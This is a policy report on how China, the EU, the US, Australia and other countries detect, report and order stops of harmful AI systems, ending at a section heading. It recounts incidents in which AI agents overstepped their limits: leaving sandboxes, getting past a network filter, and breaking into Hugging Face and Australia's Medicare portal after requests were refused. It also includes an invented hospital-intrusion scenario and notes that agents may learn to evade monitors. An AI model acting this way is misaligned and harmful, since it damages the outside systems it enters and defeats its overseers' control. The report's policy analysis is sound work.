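TC260's practice guides are not binding, so a company's legal duty to report comes from the cybersecurity measures and content rules. The guide is still useful, because a company that has already chosen its response team and practised with it will act faster.

TC260's guide covers data leaks and attacks on models as well as content, so Trivium China's headline, *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025), describes it too narrowly. But the guide is not really a plan for escaped agents. Concordia AI found only brief references in it to AI-driven cyberattacks and none to loss of control. Retraining, one of the guide's containment measures, could also destroy the evidence of an escape.

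### Who can order a stop in China

The CAC and its local offices have the clearest power over AI services. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, the authorities can order a provider to suspend its service if a violation is serious or the provider refuses to correct it. They can also act through app stores. In September 2025 the CAC announced that the authorities had ordered stores to delist a Zhejiang company's face-swapping app, according to the law firm Merits & Tree (2025). The company had skipped a required safety assessment and failed to label the app's output clearly. Delisting stops new downloads, but people who already have an app can keep using it until someone turns off its servers.

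Chinese authorities have broader powers in emergencies. Under the Emergency Response Law, the government in charge can suspend business activities that might make the harm worse after an accident. The State Council can also approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular area. Both powers are older than AI agents, but an official could plausibly use either against one.

Together these powers let China quickly stop an AI service that is open to the public. They are less suited to a laboratory's internal tests, because the generative AI measures exempt systems that the public can't use. A local government could still invoke the Emergency Response Law if a test caused an accident in its area. If the only victims were abroad, the legal basis for intervening would be much weaker.

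### The EU's national procedure

Article 79 of the AI Act covers AI systems that endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The procedure has four stages:

1. A national market surveillance authority that has good reason to suspect such a risk evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. There is no deadline for this.
2. If the system doesn't comply, the authority orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. The operator gets at most 15 working days, and the authority can allow less.
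3. If the operator fails to act, the authority restricts or bans the system in its own country, or has it withdrawn or recalled. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states.
4. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the case involves a practice that the Act prohibits. If nobody objects, the other countries must restrict the system too. If someone does, the Commission normally has six months to decide who is right.

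An operator could keep a dangerous system on sale for up to three weeks after the evaluation ended, though the authority could set a deadline of one day instead. Companies normally have at least ten working days to respond before an authority issues an order, but the authority can skip this step when the matter is urgent. The evaluation is therefore likely to cause most of the delay, especially if the authority has few staff who understand the system.

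The postponement of the high-risk rules also limits the use of Article 79, which depends on finding that a system breaks the Act. Most of the rules that a dangerous hiring or medical system might break will not apply until December 2027. In the meantime, authorities can still use the EU's general law on product safety checks, which also covers AI systems and requires them to deal with products that pose a serious risk.

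Italy has already used data protection law to stop an AI system much faster. Its data protection authority questioned the Chinese company DeepSeek about its chatbot on 28 January 2025, and two days later ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The authority could act quickly because it did not have to decide whether the model was dangerous. Data protection law would not help if an AI agent damaged a factory without processing anyone's personal data.

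### The Commission's power over models

Article 93 applies to general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The Commission may request that a provider:

- comply with its obligations under the Act
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

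The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request, so the word "request" is misleading. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding.

Only the second kind of request explicitly requires an evaluation first. On a literal reading, the Commission could ask for a withdrawal without one, although a court would surely expect good evidence. That would let the Commission act within days if a model were causing obvious harm. Its first inquiry has been much slower. In late November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were still answering questions about break-ins that had happened by July.

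The third power also applies to models on the market. A company can hardly withdraw or recall a model it has never released, so the Commission would have to rely on its power to make companies reduce risks. The companies could then argue that the Act doesn't cover testing at all, a question that is already in dispute.

### The June directive and the hold on GPT-5.6

No US agency appears to have a general legal power to stop an AI system, but the Trump administration restricted two companies' models in June 2026.

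It first sent Anthropic an export-control directive, and the company then disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers. Export controls restrict what foreigners can obtain, but American customers lost access too. One possible reason is that export rules can cover foreign nationals inside the United States, and an online service can't easily check every user's nationality.

The stop hurt organizations that had done nothing wrong. Legion, a legal technology start-up, sued the government, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The National Security Agency, which had been testing Mythos, reportedly lost access during the dispute. Hashim reports both in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, and adds that Anthropic's staff met officials in late June to discuss easing the ban.

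Later that month the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices reportedly made the decision because of the model's hacking abilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview period, and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

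Hashim sees the hold as the clearest sign that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. He approves of the government's decision to act, even though it had no defined standard for when a model is safe to release. The lack of a standard is a serious weakness, because outsiders cannot tell whether an order is about safety or politics. At the time, officials reportedly found Anthropic's chief executive "too difficult to talk to". A fair emergency power would let officials stop a model immediately but require them to justify the order in court within days.

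The hold also applied only to the public release of GPT-5.6. About two weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, using models that included a version of GPT-5.6. The White House had kept the model from the public because it might be used for hacking, but the hold could not prevent OpenAI's own agents from hacking with it.

### American exercises, playbooks and guidance

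CISA held its first exercise on AI incidents in June 2024. More than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working through a simulated attack on a system that used AI, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. They looked for gaps in response plans and in how companies and agencies share information.

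CISA used the lessons in a playbook it published in January 2025. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents with CISA and how it will use that information. Like the exercise, the playbook mostly covers cases in which the AI system is what Nelson calls the "victim or target". A hospital whose network an AI agent had broken into would find more help in CISA's ordinary guidance on intrusions.

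The US administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for agencies to add AI to their existing incident response plans. It assigned the Commerce Department, with NIST in the lead, to include AI incidents in standards and response frameworks, according to *AI Incident Management*, which Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented at NIST's workshop in May. Adding AI to existing plans is a sensible way to start, since organizations such as hospitals don't want a separate plan for each type of incident.

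The federal guidance of October 2026 is more specific. According to National Law Review, it advises laboratories to automatically shut down the affected agent's run and pause similar agents. They should then revoke any passwords the agent obtained, rebuild the compromised systems and close any hidden routes back in. Humans should check the key facts with help from models of a different family, because a model from the same family might share the agent's faults.

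Before restarting, the laboratory should test its monitors and shutdown mechanisms, and check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. It should also record what risk remains. In training, the recovery should also avoid reinforcing the behaviour that caused the incident or making that behaviour harder to detect. For example, if developers penalised an agent whenever a monitor caught it escaping, the agent might learn to avoid the monitor.

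This is a good plan for a company that wants to stop its own AI agent, but it gives no government agency the power to order a stop. The Super Intelligence Force has promised contingency plans for emergencies, but is not known to have published any by early December.

Scott Kupor of the task force said in October that there was "no magical kill switch", MeriTalk reported. He was arguing that an American slowdown would not stop rival countries from developing AI. He may be right, but that has little bearing on whether the government should be able to stop one dangerous system.

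### The companies' own pauses

The fastest stops on record are probably those that companies imposed on themselves, because the people who decided to stop were also able to carry it out. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's September pauses. Several of these pauses involved reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.

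| Date in 2026 | Company | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy, for two weeks; its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | Cyber evaluations with outside partners, and riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks |
| After an incident on 20 September | OpenAI | One training run, in which an agent had got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot |
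| By 25 September | OpenAI | All other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools |

OpenAI's last pause came within five days of the September incident, but the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. If that is right, OpenAI took much longer to respond. The company stopped the training runs itself, and no government clearly had the power to stop them.

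A company can only stop an AI system's harmful activity once it has noticed it, though. OpenAI identified its agents in the Hugging Face attack only after the attack had ended, so even an instant shutdown would have come too late. A company also decides for itself when to restart. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, but nobody outside the company could enforce that promise.

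### An agent enters a hospital abroad

Suppose a laboratory is testing an unreleased agent that has to find some medical statistics. The agent leaves its sandbox and enters the network of a hospital group in another country, which serves 400,000 people in a region of several million. These are the events, all invented:

- Hour 0: the agent logs in with a password it found online. Nobody at the hospital or the laboratory notices.
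- Hour 2: its searches crash the patient records system. Hospital staff find an intruder and disconnect that system, but the agent still has access to the appointments system.
- Hour 9: a security contractor traces the intruder to cloud servers that the laboratory rents. The hospital emails the laboratory.
- Hour 10: someone at the laboratory reads the email, ends the run and revokes the agent's passwords.
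- Hour 14: a patient dies because doctors could not see her records in time.

Each column of the table gives the rules for organisations in that jurisdiction. For example, if the laboratory is in California and the hospital is in France, the laboratory's duties are in the US column and the hospital's are in the EU column.

| Question | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0: does any reporting deadline start? | No | No | No |
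| Hour 2: whom must the hospital tell? | The provincial cyberspace office by hour 6, or its sector's authority and the police by hour 3 if it is critical infrastructure | The cybersecurity authority by hour 26, and the data protection authority by hour 74 if personal data is at risk | No general federal deadline in hours; up to 60 days for a leak of health records |
| Hour 2: who may order the hospital's systems offline? | The hospital, or the government handling the emergency | The hospital, or in serious cases the cybersecurity authority | The hospital; no general federal power |
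| Hour 9: who outside the laboratory may order it to stop the agent? | Probably the police; no specific rule for internal tests | No clear rule; the Commission's power over untested and unreleased models is in dispute | No agency with a clear power; a court could |
| Hour 10: whom must the laboratory tell? | No clear duty, though a 24-hour duty on security defects might apply | The AI Office within 5 days if it signed the Code, though the Act may not cover tests | No clear duty; the White House demand is not binding |
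| Hour 14: does the death change the laboratory's duties? | Probably not | It strengthens the case that this is a serious incident | Yes, if California counts this as loss of control: a report within 15 days |

Only China's reporting deadline expires before the laboratory stops the agent. An early report could help the authorities warn other hospitals, but the provincial office has no authority over a foreign laboratory and may not know that the intruder is an AI agent.

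The hospital's government can't order the laboratory to do anything in any of these cases. It would have to ask the laboratory's government, which might not have a clear power to give such an order either. The request would be unlikely to get through both bureaucracies in the hour between the hospital's email and the shutdown.

Before hour 9, American prosecutors would struggle to show that the laboratory knew about the intrusion. They would have a much stronger case under anti-hacking law if the laboratory read the email and left the agent running. If the hospital has found the right company to sue, it could also ask a US court for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant the same day.

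The easiest improvement would be at the laboratory, where a monitor that detected the agent leaving its sandbox could have ended the run at hour 0, before the hospital lost anything. If the monitor failed, an emergency telephone line that victims could easily find would still have helped. The October guidance recommends channels for incoming reports, but a channel is only useful in an emergency if someone answers it at night. The cloud company could have been another safeguard, since it could suspend the servers as soon as the hospital convinced it that the complaint was genuine.

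### An open-weight model

Suppose the hospital's intruder is an agent built on a downloaded open-weight model, and an unknown person is running it on rented servers that have no connection to the model's developer. The Commission could request a recall, the CAC could order the developer's service offline, and the White House could call the developer's chief executive, but none of these actions would affect the agent.

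When someone uses an open-weight model to run a harmful agent on a rented server, the cloud company can suspend the account. That may be enough if the person is careless or the agent can't copy itself. But anyone with the model's weights can rent another server, perhaps in a country whose authorities respond slowly. Websites that distribute models can remove the files, which makes new copies harder to find but leaves existing ones in place. An authority's emergency plan for open-weight models should therefore focus on finding the servers, blocking their traffic and helping likely targets fix the weaknesses the agent exploits.

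A single order can stop an open-weight model only before its release. China largely gives up this opportunity because its rules exempt developers that only publish a model. According to AI Safety in China, a group of Chinese legal and industry experts argued in *Science* that this exemption encourages innovation, but suggested more caution for frontier models because of possible extreme misuse. A pre-release hold like the one on GPT-5.6 would accomplish more for an open-weight model, since OpenAI could still have disabled GPT-5.6 after release.

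## How other countries handle AI incidents

Most countries have no company that trains frontier models. If an AI agent causes damage in one of these countries, the people who can explain why probably work abroad, for a company that the local government doesn't regulate.

South Korea and Vietnam have passed AI laws, and Brazil's Senate has approved one. Britain and Singapore leave AI to their existing regulators and have technical institutes that test models. Japan and India rely mainly on guidance and cooperation. Canada's AI bill lapsed in 2025. Australia had no AI law when an OpenAI agent entered its Medicare portal in June 2026, and it now plans to introduce one in 2027.

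The table describes each law as passed or proposed. Later decrees may have added details, especially in South Korea and Vietnam.

| Country | AI law or policy | Duty to report AI incidents | An older duty that may apply | Main authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026 | None for individual incidents | Hacked online services: 24 hours | Ministry of Science and ICT |
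| Vietnam | Law on AI, in force since 1 March 2026 | Serious incidents, through a national portal; the law gives no number of hours | Personal data breaches: 72 hours | Ministry of Science and Technology |
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023, passed by the Senate in December 2024 | Would cover serious incidents; a regulator would set the deadline | Personal data breaches: 3 working days | Data protection authority, under the bill |
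| Britain | No general AI law | None | Personal data breaches: 72 hours | Existing regulators, with advice from the AI Security Institute |
| Singapore | Voluntary frameworks | None | Cyber incidents at critical infrastructure: 2 hours | Cyber Security Agency, for cyber incidents |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025 | None | Personal data breaches: about 3 to 5 days | AI Strategy Headquarters, for policy |
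| India | AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 | None; the guidelines propose a database | Cyber incidents: 6 hours | CERT-In, the national computer emergency team |
| Canada | None since its bill lapsed in January 2025 | None | Personal data breaches: as soon as feasible | No AI regulator |
| Australia | Legislation planned for 2027 | Proposed | Serious cyber incidents at critical infrastructure: 12 hours | Australian Signals Directorate, for cyber incidents |

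As in China and the EU, the older rules mostly require the victim to report. India's rule comes closest to mentioning incidents caused by AI. Its 2022 list of reportable events includes attacks on AI systems, but it treats AI as the target.

### AI laws in South Korea, Vietnam and Brazil

South Korea's strictest safety duties are in Article 32 of the AI Basic Act and apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, among other conditions. Companies with such systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must also report to the ministry how they have done this. The article doesn't require a separate notice when an incident happens, so a company could report its response plan to the ministry without reporting an incident in which it used the plan.

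The ministry can investigate a suspected violation and order the company to stop or correct it. The maximum fine for ignoring an order is 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. OpenAI has said it spends more than $500,000 a day, about 25 times the maximum Korean fine, searching its records for misbehaving agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

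The act also requires large foreign AI companies with no office in South Korea to appoint a local representative. This gives officials a local contact, but the company may still not call them when it has a warning to give. For example, OpenAI already had a team in Australia when it sent its warning about Medicare to a public inbox.

Vietnam's law requires developers and providers to urgently fix, suspend or withdraw a system after a serious incident and to notify the authorities. Deployers and users must also record and report the incident. This is sensible for a country that imports most of its AI, because the authorities can reach a Vietnamese hospital much more easily than a laboratory in California. But if a foreign AI agent attacked an organisation's website, that organisation would be neither a deployer nor a user, so it isn't clear that anyone would have to report an incident like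 the Medicare breach in Vietnam. Systems that were already operating in March 2026 have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in health, education and finance.

Brazil's bill would require developers and deployers to report serious incidents, including threats to life, disruption of critical infrastructure and grave violations of fundamental rights. The bill leaves the reporting deadline to a regulator, which could change it without new legislation.

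### Britain's institute without a regulator

Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the best known of the government bodies that test AI models, but it can't compel a developer to give it access. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights described the law on AI as patchy and confused, with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, is mostly about discrimination, privacy and redress, but the lack of coordination also affects incidents. If a foreign AI agent copied patient records from a British hospital, the hospital would have to tell the data protection regulator, but the institute might hear about it only if someone chose to report it there too.

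In November, a second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in British safeguards in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They include the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to stop unsafe development. Developers had told the MPs that they wouldn't release unsafe models. But each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether it has met it, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, a summary of the report. Former employees also described contracts and financial pressures that discourage staff from speaking up.

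The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Under its plan:

- ministers would decide which risks are acceptable
- the institute would supply technical evidence
- a new regulator would have the power to pause risky training and testing, block a release or suspend a service.

The power over training would be the most important, because no government clearly had it during the summer's break-ins. A British regulator could use it on at least one leading laboratory, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. For a model being trained in California, the regulator would still need the company's cooperation.

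The committee is right to want the regulator separate from the institute, because a testing body can cause incidents and shouldn't judge its own. In the British test that went wrong in July, for example, agents took unauthorised actions against outsiders.

The British government has so far relied on persuasion. Around the start of December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked companies to be open about risks and report incidents quickly. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also commits him to seeking an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

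Singapore has a similar arrangement with shorter deadlines. Its frameworks for generative AI and AI agents are voluntary, but a bank must tell the financial regulator within an hour of discovering a severe technology failure or security breach, whether or not AI caused it. So the regulator may hear of an AI incident at a bank long before anyone knows that AI was involved.

### Japan, India and Canada

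Under Japan's AI Promotion Act, the government must analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance based on its findings. Companies are expected to cooperate, but the Act has no fines. This could work well with a Japanese company that deals with the same ministries every year, but it gives the government much less influence over a foreign laboratory that has never heard from those ministries and doesn't want to explain its actions.

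India's guidelines recommend a national database of AI incidents, so that officials can spot patterns across reports. A database could help with harms that are hard to recognize from a single case, such as discrimination by a lending model. But it would depend on voluntary reports, because the guidelines don't require anyone to submit them.

Canada came closer to a binding duty with its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have required anyone responsible for a high-impact system to notify a minister as soon as feasible if the system's use caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. The bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Evan Solomon, who became minister for AI that May, said he would not bring it back in full, and no replacement is known to have become law. Canada still has an AI safety institute and a voluntary code for generative AI.

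### How the agent entered the Medicare portal

The Medicare portal gives researchers aggregate statistics, and OpenAI's agent first used it normally. When the portal rejected some of its requests, the agent chose to "scale the fence", as Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles put it in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

It did so without an account or password, by getting the server to carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. According to OpenAI's email, quoted in Information Age's timeline, the agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings and obtained a list of files. It also created a small test file on the server and read it back. The file did no damage, but it showed that the agent could change things on a government server as well as read them.

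OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, later told the parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". Presumably, a criminal could have done the same. The portal was an old system, and the minister responsible asked for its data to move to a better-protected site. At the end of September the government ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

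The government's first account of the wider activity was too reassuring. Marles said the agent's contact with three other government websites appeared "entirely normal". One was the website of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the statistics institute whose non-public data the agent had tried to get first. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state websites.

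### What happened after the email

OpenAI said it spent the time between finding the breach and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The company could have sent a short notice in August and the details later, as China's and California's rules both allow. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to both the delay and the use of a public inbox.

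The government then moved slowly too. On 17 September, a week after the email, the Australian Signals Directorate helped arrange a call with OpenAI's security team for five days later. The next day, ministerial staff were worried about publicity. OpenAI had just disclosed six other incidents and promised to publish those that were ready within six business days. Services Australia's security chief replied that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the Medicare breach without mutual consent.

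A victim has good reason to ask for silence while the flaw is still open, but the portal had been offline since 15 September. Further silence mainly let the government choose when to announce the breach, and it could also have delayed a warning to other agencies with similar systems. Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time.

A briefing for the minister on 18 September said that the incident had no regulatory implications. That was probably correct under the law at the time, because Australia's reporting duties for critical infrastructure fall on the operator and start when the operator becomes aware of an incident. Services Australia had noticed nothing in almost three months, and Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. A stricter duty on victims would have made no difference, because only OpenAI knew about the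 breach.

It also emerged at the hearing that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and was still working through about 50 petabytes of records. Four laboratories had made only about 30 cases public, although one case can affect several organisations. Anthropic told the hearing that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites.

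### Australia's proposals

The Australian government announced in July, before it knew of the breach, that it would introduce national standards for AI. Albanese, Ayres and Charlton presented them in *AI in Australia's interests* largely as a way to capture the benefits of AI on Australian terms. The breach made incident reporting one of the top priorities for the standards.

On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident, accepted them all, and promised to legislate safety duties for frontier AI companies. It kept the review itself secret. A parliamentary committee's final report, published by 2 December, goes into more detail and makes 46 recommendations. Neither the recommendations nor the promised duties are law yet.

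| Question | Rapid review | Government's announcement | Parliamentary committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies report incidents? | The government should "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit | Yes, "rapidly" | Yes, with clear deadlines |
| Does the law protect a company that reports? | The government should explore options, including for near misses | Not mentioned | Regulators could not use certain required reports to impose penalties, but could investigate independently |
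| What penalties could follow? | Possible criminal penalties, including a new offence | "Significant penalties", enforced by a new regulator | Penalties for non-compliance |

The Australian government's promise on AI incident reporting sets no deadline, but news reports have conflated it with the recommendation of a review. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that Australia will make companies report rogue behaviour immediately. The review's wording, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is weaker than that. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government has yet to define an incident, a frontier company or "rapidly".

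The announced duties would sensibly apply to any frontier AI company that wishes to operate in Australia, and would cover security at every stage of development. It is open to argument whether the EU's AI Act covers a model in testing. Australia could avoid that argument by making safe testing a condition of doing business there, even for models not on sale in Australia.

The companies would also have to allow independent evaluation of their models. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee wants evaluators to be embedded in laboratories and have "employee-like access", and suggests laboratories training models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. Otherwise Australia would have to keep its own staff in San Francisco. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the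 qualified people would come from, and the government has not really answered.

### A crime of failing to prevent harm

The most unusual proposal is a new criminal offence. Bot Mutiny describes how a company would be guilty if a model it had developed behaved harmfully and the company had not taken "reasonable steps" to stop this. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

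Such an offence avoids the difficulty of proving intent, because liability depends on what the company did beforehand. Australia has used this approach since 2024 for companies whose employees or agents bribe foreign officials. A company can defend itself by showing that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

If the offence had existed in June, a prosecutor would have pointed out that OpenAI ran a model without its full safeguards on the open internet and took up to 55 days to notice the breach. OpenAI would probably have replied that the task was harmless and that it searched its old records without being told to. I expect the case would have depended on what other laboratories were doing at the time, an awkward comparison because several of them were making similar mistakes. Albanese didn't directly answer when reporters asked whether the breach would have broken the proposed laws.

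AI researcher Toby Walsh thinks the people who run the companies should be criminally liable, because the companies are too rich for fines to hurt. The offence as described applies to the company, which can't go to prison, so a conviction might only lead to another fine. The law firm Piper Alderman lists directors' liability as an open question.

Australia didn't fully test its existing law either. Marles said in September that the breach raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the Australian Federal Police said in November they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun a criminal investigation. The victim was a government agency, so the government could have made that report itself.

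### Countries without a frontier developer

Australia could investigate its own systems, summon OpenAI's executives and threaten new laws, but it could not inspect the company's logs or stop its training runs. Kwon came to Sydney because OpenAI wanted to keep the goodwill of a rich country where it does business. OpenAI might have sent only the email to a poorer country that had the same breach.

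The Australian plan tries to use access to the Australian market to gain legal power over AI developers. That should work on companies with many Australian customers. It would work less well for a small country, because a developer might withdraw rather than accept embedded evaluators, and it would have no effect on a developer with no customers there. Withdrawal wouldn't protect the country either, because an agent can reach a public website there even if its developer sells nothing in the country.

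The Australian government also hopes to attract model training to the country, partly because it believes this would bring "access and influence" with frontier companies. If the computers were in Australia, its courts could act on them. But a company can train one model in Australia and test another in California, and the Medicare breach came from a test that Australia didn't know about.

Small countries may do better by copying a reporting rule that AI companies already follow. A company that has prepared an incident report for the EU can send it to another government with little extra work. A country that sets its own definition and deadline gives the company a reason to argue or leave. The victim's country should receive the report even if the harm looks minor, because its officials are the ones who can check what else the agent touched.

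A country can take other measures without anyone's consent, such as retiring old systems, placing canaries on its networks and publishing one urgent contact for AI incidents that staff also monitor at weekends. Services Australia's staff opened OpenAI's email on a Friday afternoon and didn't start checking the flaw until Monday.

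## Industrial self-reliance and AI safety

After the Medicare breach, Australia had to rely on a foreign company for most of the facts. China's leaders want to avoid such dependence by building the country's own chips, software and models, a policy they call self-reliance. They also want systems to warn of AI risks and respond to emergencies. Since April 2025 they have called for both in the same speech and the same plans, without explaining in much detail why the two belong together.

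### The Politburo session of April 2025

The Politburo holds a study session roughly every six weeks, where an outside expert lectures and Xi Jinping speaks. The session of 25 April 2025 was its first on AI since October 2018, according to a translator's note to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The only public record of Xi's remarks is a summary by Xinhua, the state news agency.

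Xi admitted that China still had weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies. He wanted a concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software to give China an AI base that is "autonomous, controllable and functioning collaboratively", in Xinhua's official English summary, *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025). In the same summary, he also asked for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response to guarantee that AI is safe, reliable and controllable.

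The Chinese text uses the same word for "controllable" in both passages, but with a different meaning in each. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* prints the Chinese beside a translation.

| Chinese term | Usual English | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 自立自强 | Self-reliance and self-strengthening | Building the country's own technology so that others cannot hold it back |
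| 自主可控 | Independent (or autonomous) and controllable | Of chips and software: China can make, change and maintain them without foreign permission |
| 可控 | Controllable | Of AI systems: someone can keep them within limits, though the summary doesn't specify who |
| 安全 | Safety or security | Protection from accidents, from deliberate harm, or from both |

The Chinese word 安全 means protection from both accidents and attacks, so an official who asks for it may want a model that doesn't make dangerous mistakes, a model that foreign spies can't sabotage, or both. Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security", and their choice can make the same policy look like engineering or counter-espionage.

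Most of this vocabulary predates the session. Xi had already argued that money cannot buy core technologies and that China should adopt only "controllable" foreign technology, as Brookings' *China as a “Cyber Great Power”* (2021) records. He also asked for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI at the 2018 session. The request for a warning and response system appears to have been new.

### The two goals in later plans

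In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through the economy. The programme's text, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (State Council, 2025), supports both breakthroughs in AI chips and systems for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The cabinet also asked for an "inclusive and prudent" approach to regulation, a stock phrase for giving new industries room to grow.

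China's national legislature approved the 2026–2030 five-year plan in March 2026. It was the first such plan since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips (DigiChina, *Forum*, 2026). In EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, Chapter 12 promises faster work on an "independent, controllable, and coordinated" hardware and software ecosystem. Chapter 14 promises AI risk management throughout a system's life, including early warning and emergency response.

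*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, finds the plan's safety wording very close to Xi's in 2025. The only specific dangers it found in the plan were data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, made the more practical suggestion of an emergency mechanism for AI, shared by several departments and with regular drills.

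The five-year plan is weak evidence that officials see a special link between chips and emergency response, because its 62 chapters cover many unrelated subjects, including ski tourism. Xi's speech is better evidence because it was only about AI. The closest thing to an explicit link is a September 2026 article by the state security minister, Chen Yixin. In the article, translated in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), Chen sets out a policy of self-reliance with innovation as the driving force and security as "the baseline requirement". He also recommends research on chips and software, alongside his proposed supervision platform, as answers to the same risks.

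China has set out its plans for industrial self-reliance in much more detail than its plans for AI safety. Under AI Plus, smart devices and AI agents are to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati treats these figures as signals to officials and companies rather than real targets. She also cites a Bloomberg report that the government plans up to 500 billion yuan (about €60 billion) in extra subsidies for the chip industry. Chapter 14 sets no budget or deadline for the warning system and names no agency to run it.

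Chinese officials have made at least three arguments for combining industrial policy with AI safety. Each rests on different premises, so someone could accept one and reject the others.

### Protecting the supply of technology

One argument is about dependence on foreign suppliers:

1. Hospitals, banks and power companies will come to rely on AI.
2. Foreign governments and companies can cut off the chips, software and models behind it, or tamper with them.
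3. A state can't keep a service running, or repair it in an emergency, if it needs help from someone who may refuse.
4. So it must be able to supply the technology itself.

The risk of being cut off is well documented. Lianhe Zaobao quotes Chen complaining that some countries use trade blacklists, technology controls and closed ecosystems to restrict others' access to advanced equipment. After the export-control directive of June 2026, Anthropic's customers in the United States also lost access to two of its models. Both sides fear tampering too, but there is less public evidence of it. The United States has long warned that Huawei's network equipment could contain hidden access for Chinese spies, which the Chinese government denies.

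The third premise is sound for emergency response, because a hospital may need its supplier within hours. But the conclusion is too strong, because a hospital could also keep a second supplier in another country or a backup system that works without AI, and either would usually cost less than a national chip industry. China itself does not apply the argument strictly. Arcesati describes a mixed approach in which companies make controlled use of foreign chips for advanced tasks while Huawei and others catch up.

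Replacing foreign suppliers also does not address most of the failures of 2026. An agent can leave its sandbox regardless of where its chips were made. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, reportedly bypassed a sandbox in Britain, and agents strayed beyond their limits on Tencent's cloud in China.

Chinese models may share faults with American ones. Several Chinese laboratories face accusations of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that Chinese leaders have pressed laboratories to use domestic hardware but have not yet put the same pressure on training methods. If the accusations are true, a model that runs entirely on Chinese chips could still have acquired faults from an American model.

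Self-reliance could also take resources away from safety. Arcesati describes Chinese AI companies as short of computing power, and a laboratory in that position has to choose between training its next model and testing its current one. Users have also had less time to find faults in new chips and software. A Chinese laboratory may plausibly have cut safety tests because it lacked computing power, and the government may plausibly have paid for chips with money meant for safety, but there is no public evidence of either.

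### Brakes that allow more speed

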